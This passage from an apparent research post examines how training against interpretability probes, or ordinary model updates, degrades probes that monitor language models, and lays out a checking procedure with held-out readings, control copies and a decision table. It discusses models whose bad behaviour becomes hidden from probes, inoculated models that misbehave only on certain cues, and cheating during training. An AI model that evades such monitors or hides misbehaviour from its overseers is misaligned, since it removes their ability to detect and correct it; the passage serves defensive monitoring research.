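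Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed an Olmo model through training on coding problems, using a probe to identify which task the prompt had assigned to which name. The probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, although the reward did not depend on the probe. A probe retrained at each checkpoint still fell to 79%, so retraining prevented only about half of the loss.

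After an update, a probe can also still rank prompts well while its false positive rate rises. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then measured 18 combinations of model update and test data. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Ranking accuracy never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

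The developer can fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the threshold again, which needs no new labels. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target. However, a correct false positive rate doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, and measuring that requires labelled harmful examples.

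### A checking procedure

Most of the work has to happen before training. The developer saves the starting model, records how well each probe works on it and sets aside a second reading that must not affect the reward, the choice of data or the decision about when to stop. The examples for this second reading should include situations in which the unwanted behaviour would benefit the model, since training is most likely to have preserved the behaviour there.

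A second probe for the same concept may not be independent enough. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes at other layers also lost accuracy, from about layer 6 upwards. A different kind of evidence would be safer. For example, a developer who trained on activations could test the model's choices between outcomes, or have an investigator without access to the training probe look for the behaviour.

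The first check after training is to run the old probe with its old threshold. If it fails, Fel and colleagues' five levels of monitoring help narrow down the reason. The first level reuses the probe unchanged, the second fits a new linear probe at the same layer, the third allows a more flexible probe there, and the fourth moves to another layer. The fifth uses a separate model to judge the input or output, so it can find bad behaviour but can't show that the trained model's activations are still readable.

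The probes then have to be compared with behaviour:

| Original probe | New probe | Behaviour | What the developer should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Better | The training probably helped, and the held-out reading should confirm it |
| Fails | Works | Better | The old probe needs replacing before anyone relies on it |
| Fails | Works | No better | The training changed the probe's score without fixing the problem |
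| Works | Works | Worse in other ways | The score rewards something besides the intended improvement |
| Fails | Fails | Seems better | Activations can't support the result, so it rests on behaviour and the held-out reading |

A check that the reading still works should include the trained model's own answers, labelled without using the probe. The behavioural tests also need prompts unlike those in training, because inoculated models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. Even if a model behaves well on all 300 independent prompts in a test, its true rate of bad behaviour on such prompts could still be about 1%.

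Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint shows what changed. To learn why, the developer also needs a control, a second copy trained on the same data for the same time but without the reading. In the harmfulness experiment, the original probe still scored 87% on the control, so training through the probe must have caused most of its fall to 64%. The developer can also steer the earlier and later models along the same direction and compare the effects. This is how Bhalla and colleagues noticed that one correction had weakened the refusal direction.

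If the held-out reading shows a problem, the developer can't adjust the training until that reading passes and then report the pass as independent evidence. The corrected model needs a new held-out reading. Since good readings are scarce, it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort and are least independent, and to save at least one for the model the developer intends to release.

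### What the laboratories do

Nanda wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports published with new models. Nanda considered its role there experimental and didn't think the safety case depended on it. This weakens the argument for reserving interpretability as a test, since less is lost by training on a reading that nobody trusts as a test yet. But it also means that companies would have few other ways to detect a problem that training against internals had hidden.

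Companies already use probes to monitor deployed models. Shire and Kim cite work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the use of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The effects of ordinary updates on such probes are an immediate concern, whatever one thinks of training on internals. Lindsey's team at Anthropic plans to catch misaligned behaviour during training. This need not involve a probe in the reward, but changing the training in response to what the team finds will put some optimisation pressure on the reading.

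Nanda doubted that frontier companies would soon train directly on models' internals, because doing so would complicate systems in which mistakes are very expensive. A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days of work. If so, the decision depends mainly on whether companies expect a benefit, and Fel and colleagues' results on cheating give them a reason to expect one.

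Those experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the probes would still work at frontier scale. The experiments also don't measure m, the share of detectably bad models that training would make undetectable. To estimate it, researchers could plant hidden behaviours in many models, as in AuditBench, and train each one against a probe that detects its behaviour. They would know which models still had the behaviour afterwards and could count how many of those the probe missed. They could then apply a held-out reading to the same models to see whether it misses the behaviour in the same cases.
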